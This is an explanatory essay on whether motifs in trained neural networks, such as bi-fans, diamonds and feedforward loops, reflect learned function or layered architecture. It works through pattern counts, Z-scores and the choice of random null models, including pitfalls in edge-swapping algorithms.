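# Whether motifs in trained neural networks reflect learned function or layered architecture

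## What is a network motif, and what are the two explanations for finding one in a trained network?

A network motif is a small pattern of connections that occurs more often in a network than in comparable random networks. Researchers studying how genes regulate one another coined the term in 2002, and others soon looked for motifs in food webs, nervous systems, electronic circuits and eventually artificial neural networks. A motif in a trained neural network has two possible explanations. Training may have produced the pattern because it helps the network do its task, or the network's layers and one-way connections may make the pattern almost inevitable, whatever the network has learned.

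An artificial neural network consists of simple computing units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a positive or negative number that sets how strongly one unit influences another. In a feedforward network, the kind this literature mostly studies, the units are arranged in layers, and signals travel from an input layer through hidden layers to an output layer. Each unit multiplies its incoming signals by the weights of their connections, adds the results and a constant of its own, and passes the total through a non-linear function. Initialisation sets the starting weights, usually at random. Training then repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error at the output and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it.

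### From weights to a graph

A motif search works on a graph, which is a set of points with arrows between some of them. In a trained network, every unit usually connects to every unit in the next layer, and hardly any weight is exactly zero. If all of these connections counted as arrows, the graph would be the same before and after training, and a motif search could find no trace of learning. Researchers therefore have to decide which connections to leave out.

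The simplest way to turn a trained network into a graph is to discard the weights near zero. Zambra, Maritan and Testolin (2020) did this in *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks*, the study that raised the question of function or layering for trained networks. They fitted a bell curve to the weights and removed every weight at which the curve stood at or above a fraction c of its peak height. For a curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ, this removes every weight whose size is at most σ√(2 ln(1/c)). If the weights follow the curve exactly, c = 0.5 puts the cut at about 1.18σ and keeps 24% of the connections, while c = 0.1 puts it at about 2.15σ and keeps only 3%. These illustrative values of c produce two graphs from the same network, one with over seven times as many arrows as the other. Zambra and colleagues chose their cut-offs by rule of thumb, though they report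 that small changes did not disturb their results.

Pruning is the other common method. The experimenter deletes weak connections, retrains the network to recover its performance, and repeats. In *Motif distribution and function of sparse deep neural networks*, Zahn, Daniel and Kutz (2024) trained 350 networks to compute the controls that would keep a simulated moth in flight, then pruned them this way. At most, they removed 98% of the weights, leaving roughly 6,600 of the 330,000 connections in each network. They then counted motifs using only each layer's mask, a table of ones and zeros showing which connections remain.

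Pruning has an advantage over thresholding because it removes connections from the working network as well as from the graph, so the remaining connections must perform the whole computation. Thresholding leaves weak weights out of the graph, but they still act in the network, and many weak connections together can outweigh a strong one. However, always pruning the smallest weights affects which patterns survive, and after pruning, Zahn and colleagues also had to remove connections leading out of units that no longer received any input.

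Either route also leaves open how to handle the sign and size of connections. A mask treats strong positive and strong negative connections alike. Zambra and colleagues instead sorted connections into classes (strongly positive, strongly negative, mild, absent), which splits a single wiring pattern into many variants with separate counts. Two people could therefore start from the same trained network and disagree about its most common pattern without either making a statistical mistake.

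### Counting patterns against chance

Four patterns come up again and again:

- In a chain, A connects to B and B connects to C.
- In a bi-fan, A and B each connect to both C and D.
- In a diamond, A connects to B and to C, and both of these connect to D, so A reaches D by two routes. Some papers call this the bi-parallel.
- In a feedforward loop, A connects to B and B to C, and A also connects directly to C.

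A raw count of any of these means little, since a big, dense network will contain thousands of chains under almost any wiring. The count has to be compared with a null model, a set of random networks that share stated properties with the real one. *Network Motifs* (Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues, 2002), the paper that made the idea general, used random networks that keep the number of arrows entering and leaving every point. Its *Supplementary Web material* describes one way to make them. The method repeatedly picks two arrows at random, say from A to B and from C to D, and swaps their ends, so that A points to D and C to B. It skips the swap if either new arrow already exists. Enough swaps randomize the wiring without changing how many arrows enter or leave each point.

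The Z-score then measures how far the real network stands from the random ones:

Z = (real count − average random count) / standard deviation of the random counts

Milo and colleagues counted 203 bi-fans in the gene network of the bacterium *E. coli*. Their random networks contained 47 on average, with a standard deviation of 12, so Z = (203 − 47)/12 = 13. The food web of Little Rock Lake has a far higher count, 3,219 chains, but the Z-score is only about 2 because the random networks averaged 3,120, with a standard deviation of 50.

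A pattern needed more than a high Z-score to count as a motif. The supplementary material also requires that fewer than 1% of random networks contain as many copies as the real one, that at least four copies occur on entirely separate sets of points, and that the real count exceed the random average by more than 10%. The lake's chains are 3% above the random average and should fail the last criterion, but the paper appears to include them among its food-web motifs. Later authors have often used the Z-score alone.

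The Z-score also depends on how much the null model allows connections to vary. Zahn and colleagues found very low scores in networks they had barely pruned, and explained that a nearly full network has few distinct ways to arrange its connections. When every layer is full, only one arrangement exists, so the standard deviation is zero and the Z-score is undefined. Motifs can therefore be identified only in a thinned version of a trained network.

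A Z-score describes one pattern, while a significance profile lists the Z-scores of all connected patterns of a given size, of which there are 13 with three points and 199 with four. Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues proposed the profile in *Superfamilies of Evolved and Designed Networks* (2004) as a way to compare networks of very different sizes. Larger networks tend to give larger Z-scores, so the profiles usually need to be normalised before they are compared. The standard method, given by Vieira, Silva and Ribeiro in *Studying and Improving Graph Neural Network-based Motif Estimation* (2025), is to divide each score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores. Scores of 30, 40 and 0 become 0.6, 0.8 and 0, but so do scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0, which are too small to be evidence of a motif. A normalised profile is therefore hard to judge without the original scores.

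### Motifs as building blocks

The idea came from Uri Alon's group at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. In *Network motifs in the transcriptional regulation network of Escherichia coli*, Shen-Orr, Milo and colleagues (2002) tried to break the wiring of gene regulation into basic building blocks. Later that year, Milo and colleagues applied the method to a much wider range of networks and found that some very different ones shared motifs. Feedforward loops and bi-fans were motifs in the gene networks of bacteria and yeast, among the neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, and in one class of electronic logic chip. The diamond was also a motif in the worm and the chips. In food webs, chains and diamonds were common, but the feedforward loop was rarer than expected by chance. Milo and colleagues suggested that the motifs differ because genes, neurons and logic chips process information, while food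 webs move energy.

It also offered a mechanism for the feedforward loop. Suppose C switches on only when it receives signals from both A and B, and B takes time to build up after A activates it. If A is active only briefly, it stops before B has built up, so C stays off. If A persists, B builds up and C switches on. When A stops, C loses one of its two signals and switches off at once. The loop therefore filters out short disturbances, which would be valuable to a cell or a sensory neuron in a noisy environment.

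The paper, subtitled *Simple Building Blocks of Complex Networks*, offered both explanations. It proposed that motifs "may have specific functions as elementary computational circuits", and added that, more generally, one could interpret them as products of the special constraints under which a network evolved. Two decades later, Bénichou, Masson and Vestergaard (2024) still write in *Compression-based inference of network motif sets* that motifs "may implement" such circuits, although Vieira and colleagues call the feedforward loop a key functional pattern in gene regulation without qualification. Biologists had begun to dispute whether a motif's frequency was evidence of function by 2004, when Artzy-Randrup and colleagues published their *Comment on "Network Motifs"* in *Science*.

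### Two explanations and three claims

According to the functional explanation, some arrangements of strong connections reduce a neural network's error on its task more than others do. Training strengthens those arrangements, so they become more common than they would be if the strong connections were unrelated to the task. If this is right, the number of copies of a pattern depends on what the network learned, and training on a task for which the pattern was useless would have produced fewer copies.

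The architectural explanation is that the layers alone make a motif common. Connections can run only from one layer to the next, which favours some patterns and excludes others. Zambra and colleagues call this effect a combinatorial bias and concede that some of their own motifs might reflect "unavoidable initial imprinting due to the topology of the model". If this explanation is right, placing the same number of strong connections at random within the same layers would produce about as many copies of the motif.

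Both explanations can be true of the same network. In an invented example, a trained network contains 200 diamonds, random networks without layers contain 50 on average, and random networks with the same layers contain 160, with a standard deviation of 10 in both cases. Z is 15 against the unlayered networks and 4 against the layered ones. Layering accounts for 110 of the 150 surplus diamonds. The other 40 might come from learning, but they might also come from the starting weights or the pruning rule.

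Both explanations can also apply to the same copies of a pattern. Layering alone may produce a diamond, and training may then set its four weights so that it computes something the network needs. The diamond would then have a function, even though layering explains why it is there.

Arguments about motifs tend to conflate three claims: that a pattern is frequent, that it can do something useful, and that it is frequent because it is useful. The first claim can be tested only by comparing the pattern's count with a null model, and the *E. coli* bi-fan passes that test easily.

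Whether a motif is useful depends on what each copy computes. Suppose that in a diamond, B switches on when A's signal exceeds 1 and C switches on when it exceeds 2, with a positive weight from B to D and an equal negative weight from C to D. D then receives a net signal only when A's signal is between 1 and 2, so the diamond detects a middle range, which a single unit with one threshold cannot do. If both weights are positive, D instead rises in two steps as A's signal increases. Because the same wiring can compute different functions, showing that diamonds can detect ranges would not establish what the diamonds in a particular network do.

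The claim that a pattern is frequent because it is useful is causal, so it needs evidence about how the pattern's count would change if its usefulness changed. Neither a high Z-score nor a persuasive account of what the pattern could compute provides that evidence. I suspect most of the appeal of motifs comes from having both and feeling that together they must establish the cause.

Statistical over-representation and importance to a network's function do not always go together. Milo and colleagues warned that their method would miss functionally important patterns that are not over-represented, and a trained network could easily depend on a circuit that occurs in it only once. Zahn and colleagues report very large Z-scores for patterns in their pruned networks but describe the link between those patterns and what the networks do as "beyond the scope of this work".

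The distinction matters most to interpretability research, which tries to explain a trained network's behaviour from its internal workings. If layering produces a motif, the motif will also appear in other layered networks, and a description of the network based on it would fit one trained on meaningless labels equally well. A researcher who mistakes the motif for a learned mechanism will therefore find it in other networks and wrongly count each case as confirmation.

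Recent work on networks with brain-derived wiring shows how easily this happens. *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* (2026) re-examined an apparent advantage of wiring taken from a connectome, a map of the connections in a nervous system. Removing a confounded initialisation and a weak random null from the comparison changed the advantage substantially. *Is Newborn Wiring Special?* (2026) describes a subtler case, in which the newborn brain's wiring had an effect that survived a correct null model. However, a generic small-world graph, with mostly local links and a few long-range ones, reached the same value when matched to the brain network. The effect was real, but it gave no evidence that evolution had specified that particular wiring.

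## Which patterns can a layered feedforward network contain at all?

In a strictly layered network, connections run only from each layer to the next. Such a network can contain only three of the 13 connected three-unit patterns and ten of the 199 connected four-unit patterns, however it is trained. All of these possible patterns except the bi-fan and the diamond are also weak evidence of learning, because their counts follow largely from how many connections enter and leave each unit.

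### Patterns of three units

In a strictly layered network, every connection runs from one layer to the next. Each step around a closed loop of connections, ignoring their direction, therefore moves either one layer forward or one layer back. The loop ends in the layer where it began, so it has as many forward steps as backward steps. This means that every loop in such a network has an even number of connections.

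If every connection runs from one layer to the next, a closed path must take as many steps along the arrows as against them. A triangle has three connections, an odd number, so it cannot occur. In a feedforward loop, for example, the route from A through B to C would put C two layers after A, while the direct connection would put it one layer after A. Two units also cannot connect to each other, because each would have to be in the layer after the other's.

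*The Origin of Motif Families in Food Webs* (Klaise and Johnson, 2016) shows all 13 connected three-unit patterns. Eight contain a two-way connection. Of the other five, the feedforward loop and the cycle (A connects to B, B to C and C to A) are triangles. That leaves the chain, the converging pattern (two units connect to a third) and the diverging pattern (one unit connects to two others). Klaise and Johnson give the same three for a perfectly layered food web, where every species eats only species from the level immediately below.

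### Patterns of four units

A connected four-unit pattern with no triangles and no two-way connections must be a star, a path or a square if we ignore the direction of its connections.

A star has one central unit joined to the other three. Zero, one, two or three of its connections can point towards the centre, and a layered feedforward network can contain all four of these patterns.

A path has three connections in a row. Each can point either way, which makes eight arrangements, but every pattern appears twice among them, once read from each end. The four distinct paths are:

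- the four-layer chain, A → B → C → D
- the zigzag, A → B ← C → D
- the merging path, A → B → C ← D
- the branching path, A ← B → C → D

A square is a closed loop, so two of its connections must run one way around it and two the other way. If connections in the same direction are next to each other, the square is a diamond. If the directions alternate, it is a bi-fan. The rule excludes the two remaining squares, which are the four-unit cycle and the chain A → B → C → D with a direct connection from A to D.

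There are therefore ten four-unit patterns, made up of four stars, four paths and two squares. A list compiled for a different purpose in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) confirms this total. Howroyd's (2023) *Number of unlabeled connected weakly graded (ranked) posets with n elements* counts ordered sets whose elements fall into ranks, with each direct link going up exactly one rank. These sets match strictly layered patterns one for one, and there are 3, 10, 42 and 202 of them with three, four, five and six elements. The corresponding totals for all connected directed patterns, from OEIS's *Number of weakly connected digraphs with n unlabeled nodes*, are 13, 199, 9,364 and 1,530,843. Layering thus permits 23% of three-unit patterns, 5% of four-unit patterns, 0.4% of five-unit patterns and about 0.01% of six-unit patterns. Random networks that ignore the layers can form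 many of the excluded patterns, so a layered network may differ sharply from them even before training.

The number of layers also limits which patterns a network can contain. Howroyd (2023), in *Triangle read by rows*, groups the same patterns by how many ranks they occupy. Of the ten four-unit patterns, four fit into two adjacent layers, five need three layers, and the chain needs four. A network with a single hidden layer has three layers in total, so it can contain nine of the ten.

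The four-unit profiles that Zambra and colleagues published appear to show exactly these ten patterns, since they describe the diamond as both ninth from the left and second to last. In their preprint, they call the fifth pattern "bi-parallel", which is the diamond's other name. Because the diamond appears separately on the axis and layering allows only one other square, their "bi-parallel" is almost certainly the bi-fan.

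### What determines how often each pattern occurs

Write k_in for the number of connections entering a unit and k_out for the number leaving it. The number of ways to choose two things from n is C(n,2) = n(n − 1)/2, and the number of ways to choose three is C(n,3) = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6. Each three-unit pattern has one unit that takes part in both connections, so its total is a sum over the units that could play that role:

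- converging patterns: the sum of C(k_in,2)
- diverging patterns: the sum of C(k_out,2)
- chains: the sum of k_in × k_out

In a small example from Zahn and colleagues, the three hidden units have one incoming connection each and two, zero and one outgoing connections respectively, so the formula for chains gives 1×2 + 1×0 + 1×1 = 3. Zahn and colleagues get the same total by multiplying the two masks and adding up the entries of the result.

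Their procedure for converging patterns sums C(n,2) over the columns of each mask. This agrees with the formula above if columns stand for receiving units, as they do in the chain example. But the accompanying text describes n as the number of outputs of an input unit, which would make the pattern diverging.

Stars can be counted from the degrees in the same way. Summing C(k_in,3), C(k_in,2) × k_out, k_in × C(k_out,2) and C(k_out,3) over all units gives the number of stars with three, two, one and no connections pointing towards the centre, respectively. Two strictly layered networks with the same in-degree and out-degree at every unit therefore contain the same number of each three-unit pattern and each star, even if their wiring otherwise differs.

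A surplus of converging patterns therefore shows only that incoming connections are unevenly distributed. For example, two units can share ten incoming connections. If each receives five, they form 10 + 10 = 20 converging patterns, but if one receives nine and the other receives one, they form 36 + 0 = 36. Training may well have caused the imbalance by concentrating strong weights on a few useful units. The surplus would then be a product of learning, but it could still be calculated from the units' degrees alone.

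Paths depend on one more property, namely which units connect to which. Every path has a middle connection. If that connection runs from unit u to unit v, the number of paths built around it is:

- four-layer chains: k_in(u) × k_out(v)
- zigzags: (k_out(u) − 1) × (k_in(v) − 1)
- merging paths: k_in(u) × (k_in(v) − 1)
- branching paths: (k_out(u) − 1) × k_out(v)

Suppose one layer has a unit with three inputs and a unit with one, and the next layer has a unit with three outputs and a unit with one. Each unit in the earlier layer has one connection to the later layer, and the two connect to different units. If the three-input unit connects to the three-output unit, there are 3×3 + 1×1 = 10 four-layer chains. If it connects to the one-output unit instead, there are 3×1 + 1×3 = 6, even though every unit's degree is the same. Path counts therefore show whether units with many inputs tend to connect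 to units with many outputs, but nothing finer.

Two units in the same layer that share s targets form C(s,2) bi-fans. A unit connected by r two-step routes to another unit two layers later forms C(r,2) diamonds with it. The units' degrees don't determine s or r.

For example, four sending units, A to D, might each have two outputs, and four receiving units, 1 to 4, might each have two inputs. If A and B both connect to 1 and 2, while C and D both connect to 3 and 4, the network contains two bi-fans. If instead A connects to 1 and 2, B to 2 and 3, C to 3 and 4, and D to 4 and 1, it contains none. Every unit has degree two in both arrangements, and the formula for zigzags gives eight for both.

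In the arrangement with two bi-fans, each of the eight zigzags is part of a bi-fan. Many motif studies would not count them separately, because they use induced patterns, which include every connection among the chosen units. *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* (2026) uses this definition, as does FANMOD, the program Zambra and colleagues used. Under it, this arrangement has no zigzags and the other has eight.

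In a strictly layered network, the choice between induced and non-induced counting affects the counts of only three of the ten four-unit patterns. A fourth connection can turn a zigzag into a bi-fan, or a merging or branching path into a diamond, but stars and four-layer chains cannot take a fourth connection. Each bi-fan contains four zigzags, and each diamond contains two merging paths and two branching paths. Induced counting leaves these out, so one set of counts can be converted exactly into the other. When an induced profile shows many bi-fans and few zigzags, the zigzags may be scarce only because those inside bi-fans were not counted.

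A profile with ten entries can thus look like more evidence than it is. Once the degrees and their pairing are known, only the numbers of bi-fans and diamonds can still vary. Among the four-unit counts, only these two can reveal a finer arrangement of connections, whether or not training produced it.

### Counting the patterns in a small network

The main network of Zambra and colleagues has 31 input units, hidden layers of 20 and 10 units, and 4 output units. With adjacent layers fully connected, it has 31×20 + 20×10 + 10×4 = 860 connections.

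To count its bi-fans, choose two units from one layer and two from the next:

C(31,2) × C(20,2) + C(20,2) × C(10,2) + C(10,2) × C(4,2) = 88,350 + 8,550 + 270 = 97,170

A diamond needs one unit at each end and two in the layer between them:

31 × 10 × C(20,2) + 20 × 4 × C(10,2) = 58,900 + 3,600 = 62,500

A four-layer chain takes one unit from every layer, so there are 31 × 20 × 10 × 4 = 24,800 of them.

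Random pruning that keeps each connection with a probability of 20%, regardless of its weight, preserves a pattern only if all its connections survive. On average, 0.2⁴ = 0.16% of the bi-fans and diamonds remain, along with 0.2³ = 0.8% of the stars and four-layer chains. The full network has no induced copies of the other three paths, because a fourth connection always joins their two ends, but they appear in large numbers once connections are missing. The table gives the induced counts for all ten patterns.

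| Pattern | Layers occupied | Full network | Average with 20% of connections |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Star, three in | 2 | 101,780 | 814 |
| Star, two in and one out | 3 | 100,600 | 805 |
| Star, one in and two out | 3 | 29,100 | 233 |
| Star, three out | 2 | 37,780 | 302 |
| Four-layer chain | 4 | 24,800 | 198 |
| Zigzag | 2 | 0 | 2,488 |
| Merging path | 3 | 0 | 800 |
| Branching path | 3 | 0 | 800 |
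| Bi-fan | 2 | 97,170 | 155 |
| Diamond | 3 | 62,500 | 100 |

Random deletion changes the ranking. Bi-fans outnumber four-layer chains by almost four to one in the full network, but chains outnumber bi-fans in the thinned network. Chains overtake diamonds when fewer than about 40% of connections remain and overtake bi-fans below about 26%. Bi-fans and diamonds together fall from 35% of all connected four-unit patterns to 4%. A researcher who compared the two networks without allowing for the number of connections might conclude that the shift from closed to open patterns served a function, although the deletions had nothing to do with any task.

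When random deletion leaves 3% of the connections, roughly the share that remained under the stricter of the previous section's two illustrative cut-offs, the network contains an average of 0.08 bi-fans and 0.05 diamonds. At 24%, the share for the milder cut-off, the averages are 322 and 207. A handful of either pattern would therefore be far more than random deletion produces at 3%, but far fewer than it produces at 24%.

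The widths of the layers matter as much as the number of connections. In the full network, 91% of the bi-fans lie between the input and the first hidden layer, and 94% of the diamonds begin at the input. A motif count for the whole network therefore mostly reflects its first two layers of connections. It would hardly change if training rearranged the connections into the output units, where the network might do most of the work of separating classes.

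Zambra and colleagues also tested a version with 20 units in the second hidden layer instead of 10. Even before training, this wider network has more possible diamonds (133,000) than bi-fans (125,590), whereas the original has more possible bi-fans than diamonds.

Zambra and colleagues sorted connections by sign and strength, which divides these counts among many versions of each pattern. With their three classes of present connection, the bi-fan has 27 versions, the diamond has 45, and the ten patterns together have 236. If the classes were equally common, the 155 bi-fans in the thinned network would average fewer than six per version, and the 100 diamonds just over two. With so few examples of each, a search through all 236 versions would probably find several that look unusually common or rare by chance.

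### Adding connections that skip layers

A layered feedforward network cannot contain triangles when every connection advances by exactly one layer. If a connection instead runs from a unit A to a unit C two layers later, any unit B on a path between them completes a triangle.

In a network without cycles, any triangle of connected units must be a feedforward loop. The three connections can point in 2³ = 8 ways, two of which form a cycle. In the other six, one unit connects to both of the others, and one of those two connects to the other, which is the definition of a feedforward loop. Finding that all the triangles in such a network are feedforward loops therefore shows nothing about what the network learned.

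In the 31-20-10-4 network, connections that skip one layer could link the input to the second hidden layer (310 connections) and the first hidden layer to the output (80). Adding all 390 turns each of the network's 7,000 three-unit chains into a feedforward loop. Then keeping a random 20% of all connections leaves 56 feedforward loops on average.

If the only added connections skip two layers, running directly from input to output, the network can contain the square that strict layering excluded, which is a chain through all four layers with a direct connection from its first unit to its last. It still can't contain triangles, because every connection advances by one layer or three, and three such steps can't form a closed loop.

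If connections can skip any number of layers, a feedforward network can contain any connected pattern without cycles. Jovovic (2005), in *Number of weakly connected acyclic digraphs on n unlabeled nodes*, gives 4 such patterns for three units and 24 for four. Strict layering allows 3 and 10. Howroyd (2021), in *Triangle read by rows*, sorts the 24 by their number of connections: eight have three (the stars and paths), nine have four, six have five and one has six. Of the 14 four-unit patterns that skips add, 13 contain at least one feedforward loop, and the other is a chain with a direct connection from its first unit to its last.

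Skip connections also make three-unit patterns more informative. The sum of k_in × k_out still gives the number of two-step routes, but the first and last units of a route may also be connected directly. Two networks with identical degrees can therefore have different numbers of open chains and feedforward loops.

Residual networks are the most common design with skips. As Zahn and colleagues point out, information in them can move downstream without passing through every layer. The skip usually adds each unit's value to that of the corresponding unit in a later layer, so it connects only matching units. In three successive layers of 100 units each, a full set of skip connections from the first layer to the third would allow a million feedforward loops, while a residual skip allows 100 × 100 = 10,000. The designer fixes these skips and training usually cannot weaken them, so every two-step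 route that survives between matching units forms a feedforward loop. Language models also use residual connections, so feedforward loops are possible in their circuits.

Food webs show how far partial layering can shape a whole motif profile. When a predator eats both a species and that species' prey, the links form a feedforward loop, with one link skipping a level. Klaise and Johnson assigned each species a level one above the average level of its prey, then calculated the standard deviation, q, of the difference in level across feeding links. In a perfectly layered web, q is zero. It is 0.17 in Crystal Lake, where a single species breaks the layering, and 1.21 in Coachella Valley, where species feed across many levels.

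Klaise and Johnson studied 46 food webs. In the 22 with the lowest q, the three patterns that strict layering allows were generally more common than in random networks with the same degrees, and the feedforward loop was rarer. In most of the others, the feedforward loop was more common than in the random networks. A simple model reproduced the low-q profiles with correlations of at least 0.9. It used only the number of species, the number at the bottom of the web, the number of feeding links and a setting adjusted to match q. It did not include any benefit of a particular pattern to a species or an ecosystem.

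The model took q from each real web, so it doesn't explain why some food webs are more layered than others, and function could still be part of the reason. Less is left unexplained in an artificial network, because its designer chooses the layers and skip connections before training.

Recurrent networks remove the last restriction by allowing cycles. *Identifying structural design principles shaping the computational abilities of recurrent neural networks* sorts every set of three units in small recurrent networks into 16 types, of which 13 are connected patterns and three have at least one unit with no connection to the other two. It also tests whether structural features can predict how well a network performs. In a strictly layered network, 11 of the 16 types would never occur, and the units' degrees would determine the counts of the other five.

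## How does the choice of random comparison decide what counts as a motif?

The same network can appear to have many motifs or none, depending on the null model. For example, an untrained network with randomly placed connections can have a bi-fan Z-score of 27 against random graphs without layers and 0.3 against random networks with the same layers. To find out whether learning produced a pattern, a researcher needs a null model that keeps the pattern's other likely causes but not the effects of learning.

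### Six null models

| Null model | What the random networks share with the real one | What cannot explain a surplus over it |
|---|---|---|
| Same size and density | Number of units and connections | The number of connections |
| Same degrees | Also each unit's in-degree and out-degree | A few units with very many connections |
| Same degrees, no cycles | Also an order of the units that every connection follows | The one-way flow of signals |
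| Layered null | The layers and the number of connections between each pair of layers | Layering |
| Layered degree-preserving null | Also each unit's in-degree and out-degree | Layering combined with uneven degrees |
| The same, with weights and signs | Also how many connections of each sign and strength enter and leave each unit | Units with unusually many strong positive or negative connections |

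The table lists the null models from loose to strict, but only roughly, because the layered null model lets the degrees vary while the two above it keep them fixed.

The loosest null model is easy to sample because a program only has to place the same number of connections between randomly chosen pairs of units. For a layered null model, it does this separately for each pair of neighbouring layers. Preserving each unit's degree, or number of connections, takes more work, but most researchers consider it necessary. Fosdick, Larremore and colleagues (2016) explain in *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* that degrees strongly constrain many other properties of a network, so almost any real network looks richly structured compared with a random one that matches only its size and density.

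### An untrained network that looks full of motifs

Suppose the untrained 31-20-10-4 network from the previous section keeps each of its 860 connections with 20% probability. On average, it has 172 connections, 155 bi-fans and 100 diamonds.

A random graph without layers has 65 × 64 = 4,160 places for a connection, because any of the 65 units can connect to any other. To have 172 connections on average, it must fill each place with a probability of 4.13%. The expected counts are then:

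- bi-fans: C(65,2) × C(63,2) × 0.0413⁴ ≈ 12
- diamonds: 65 × 64 × C(63,2) × 0.0413⁴ ≈ 24

These figures include copies with extra connections among the four units. Leaving those copies out would lower both averages and make the layered network look even more unusual.

The standard deviations are about 5.4 for bi-fans and 9.1 for diamonds, so the untrained network's Z-scores are 27 and 8. The unlayered graphs also contain 18 or 19 feedforward loops on average, with a standard deviation of about 6. The layered network has none, so its Z-score for that pattern is −3. A researcher could therefore report two motifs and an anti-motif (a pattern rarer than expected by chance) in an untrained network.

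Layering has two opposing effects on these counts. It confines the connections to 860 possible places instead of 4,160, which makes each place 4.8 times as likely to be filled and any given set of four places about 550 times as likely to be completely filled. But it also reduces the number of positions where a pattern fits, by a factor of 42 for bi-fans and 130 for diamonds. Bi-fans are therefore 13 times as common as in the unlayered graphs, and diamonds are four times as common.

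Keeping the degrees removes only part of the problem. The second row of the next table uses an approximation that gives each pair of units a connection probability matching the average degrees in each layer.

| Random networks | Average bi-fans | Average diamonds |
|---|---:|---:|
| Same size and density | 12 | 24 |
| Same degrees, no layers | about 80 | about 24 |
| Same layers and number of connections between them | 148 | 97 |

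Degrees account for about half of the surplus bi-fans and almost none of the surplus diamonds. A diamond needs units that both receive from one layer and send to another, and random networks without layers scatter the input units' connections over all the later units. The layered null model accounts for nearly all of both surpluses. Its averages are slightly below 155 and 100 because it fixes the number of connections between the three pairs of layers at 124, 40 and 8. The standard deviation for bi-fans is a little over 20, so the 155 bi-fans have a Z-score of about 0.3.

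### Swapping connections

The swap described in the first section is the usual way to keep the degrees. For a layered degree-preserving null, the two swapped connections must also run between the same two layers. Otherwise the swap can break the layering. For example, if one connection runs from an input to the first hidden layer and the other from the first hidden layer to the second, the swap creates one connection that skips a layer and one that stays within a layer.

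A program that samples this null model takes the following steps:

1. Choose two connections at random from the same pair of layers.
2. Exchange their targets, unless one of the new connections already exists.
3. Count the attempt, whether or not the exchange took place.
4. After a fixed number of attempts, save the network and count its patterns.

The third step is easy to get wrong. *Switching edges to randomize networks* (Carstens and Horadam, 2016) gives an example with three units, where a unit may connect to itself. Exactly five networks have the required degrees. One of them is a single swap away from all four others, while each of the others is one swap away from only three networks. If the program counts only successful swaps, it visits the best-connected network 1/4 of the time and each of the others 3/16 of the time. If it also counts refused swaps, it visits each network 1/5 of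 the time, as it should. In code, the two versions differ by the position of one bracket. *Sampling random graphs with specified degree sequences* (2021) applies the same correction by sampling the current network again after a refused swap.

Carstens and Horadam also found an error in MFinder, a popular motif-search program. For networks whose connections have no direction, the program tried only one of the two ways to swap the ends of each pair of connections. In the worst case they describe, an implementation with this error rejects every swap, so all its "random" networks are copies of the real one. The error, which MFinder's developers corrected in 2015, did not affect directed networks, which include feedforward neural networks.

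Too few swaps cause a different problem, because the random networks still resemble the real one. In *On the uniform generation of random graphs with prescribed degree sequences*, Milo, Kashtan and colleagues found that the number of feedforward loops in the *E. coli* network settled after about one swap per connection. They report that around 100 attempts per connection are more than adequate for many networks. They also tested a faster method, which cuts every connection into two loose ends and rejoins them at random. This method is slightly biased, but that rarely matters much. For feedforward loops in the worm's nervous system, swapping gave a Z-score of 3.6 and rejoining gave 3.0.

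*Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks* falls far short of that number. Its degree-preserving controls for the fly's wiring used 250,000 successful swaps on about 1.5 million connections, or 0.17 per connection. Each swap moves two connections, so about 70% of them probably never moved. This weakens one of the paper's two main results, that the fly network was less active than fully random controls but not less active than the degree-preserving ones. We would expect a control that keeps most of the fly's wiring to behave like the fly network. The other result, that a shared random initialisation removed the fly network's advantage in early loss, does not depend on the swaps.

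Swapping also works only if it can reach every permitted network. It can for a layered degree-preserving null, because keeping the degrees fixes the row and column totals of each mask, and a series of swaps can turn any mask into any other with the same totals. Carstens and Horadam cite a 1963 proof of this by Herbert Ryser.

Extra conditions can break this guarantee. Tabourier, Roth and Cointet (2010), in *Generating constrained random graphs using multiple edge switches*, give a small example with seven permitted networks. Moving two or three connections at a time leaves the networks in three groups with no route between them, while moving four at a time links them all. Tabourier and colleagues therefore suggest moving more and more connections at once until the measured counts stop changing, although larger moves fail more often.

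The strictest null model in the table can run into this problem. To preserve weights and signs, a program can sort connections into classes, such as strongly positive, strongly negative and mild, and swap only connections of the same class. Suppose three units each connect to all three units in the next layer, and each of the six units has one connection of each class. There are 12 such arrangements, but every swap fails because another connection already occupies the new position. Changing one arrangement into another requires moving at least six connections at once. A program that swaps pairs would therefore return the real network every time, and a researcher might conclude that no other arrangement was possible.

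### Random networks without cycles

Some null models for one-way networks keep the direction of flow but not the layers. In *Random acyclic networks*, Karrer and Newman (2009) fix the order of the units and each unit's in-degree and out-degree. To apply their method to a neural network, a program can number the units from output to input, then take each unit in turn and join each of its outgoing connections to a randomly chosen free incoming end at a lower-numbered unit. This is much faster than swapping because the running time is proportional to the number of connections.

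The order matters more than the absence of cycles. In their longer paper, *Random graph models for directed acyclic networks*, Karrer and Newman (2009) point out that real networks usually lack cycles because something orders their members. For example, scientific papers can cite only earlier papers. Their model closely predicted how the chance of a citation varied with the positions of two papers among 27,221 physics papers. Random networks with the same degrees but no order would show no such variation. The order can also explain structure that researchers had attributed to something else. Karrer and Newman show that networks that grow by attaching new members preferentially to popular ones are random once the order and the degrees are fixed, even though they seem to contain correlations beyond chance.

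An ordering of the units is too loose a constraint for a strictly layered network, because it permits connections from an input straight to an output or between two units of the same hidden layer. The random networks can therefore contain feedforward loops, which are impossible in the real one. Karrer and Newman's method can also connect the same two units twice. This is rare in large, sparse networks, but a mask cannot represent it.

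*Motifs in Directed Acyclic Networks* (Carstens, 2013) introduced null models that keep the order and the degrees without creating double connections. In three real networks without cycles, every null model tested gave the same motifs. However, ordinary swapping sometimes also produced anti-motifs that contained cycles, which were false discoveries because the real networks could not have contained those patterns. The summary of Carstens's 2017 thesis, *Topology of Complex Networks*, therefore recommends swaps that respect the order. The agreement on motifs may not carry over to neural networks, since strict layering excludes far more patterns than a ban on cycles does.

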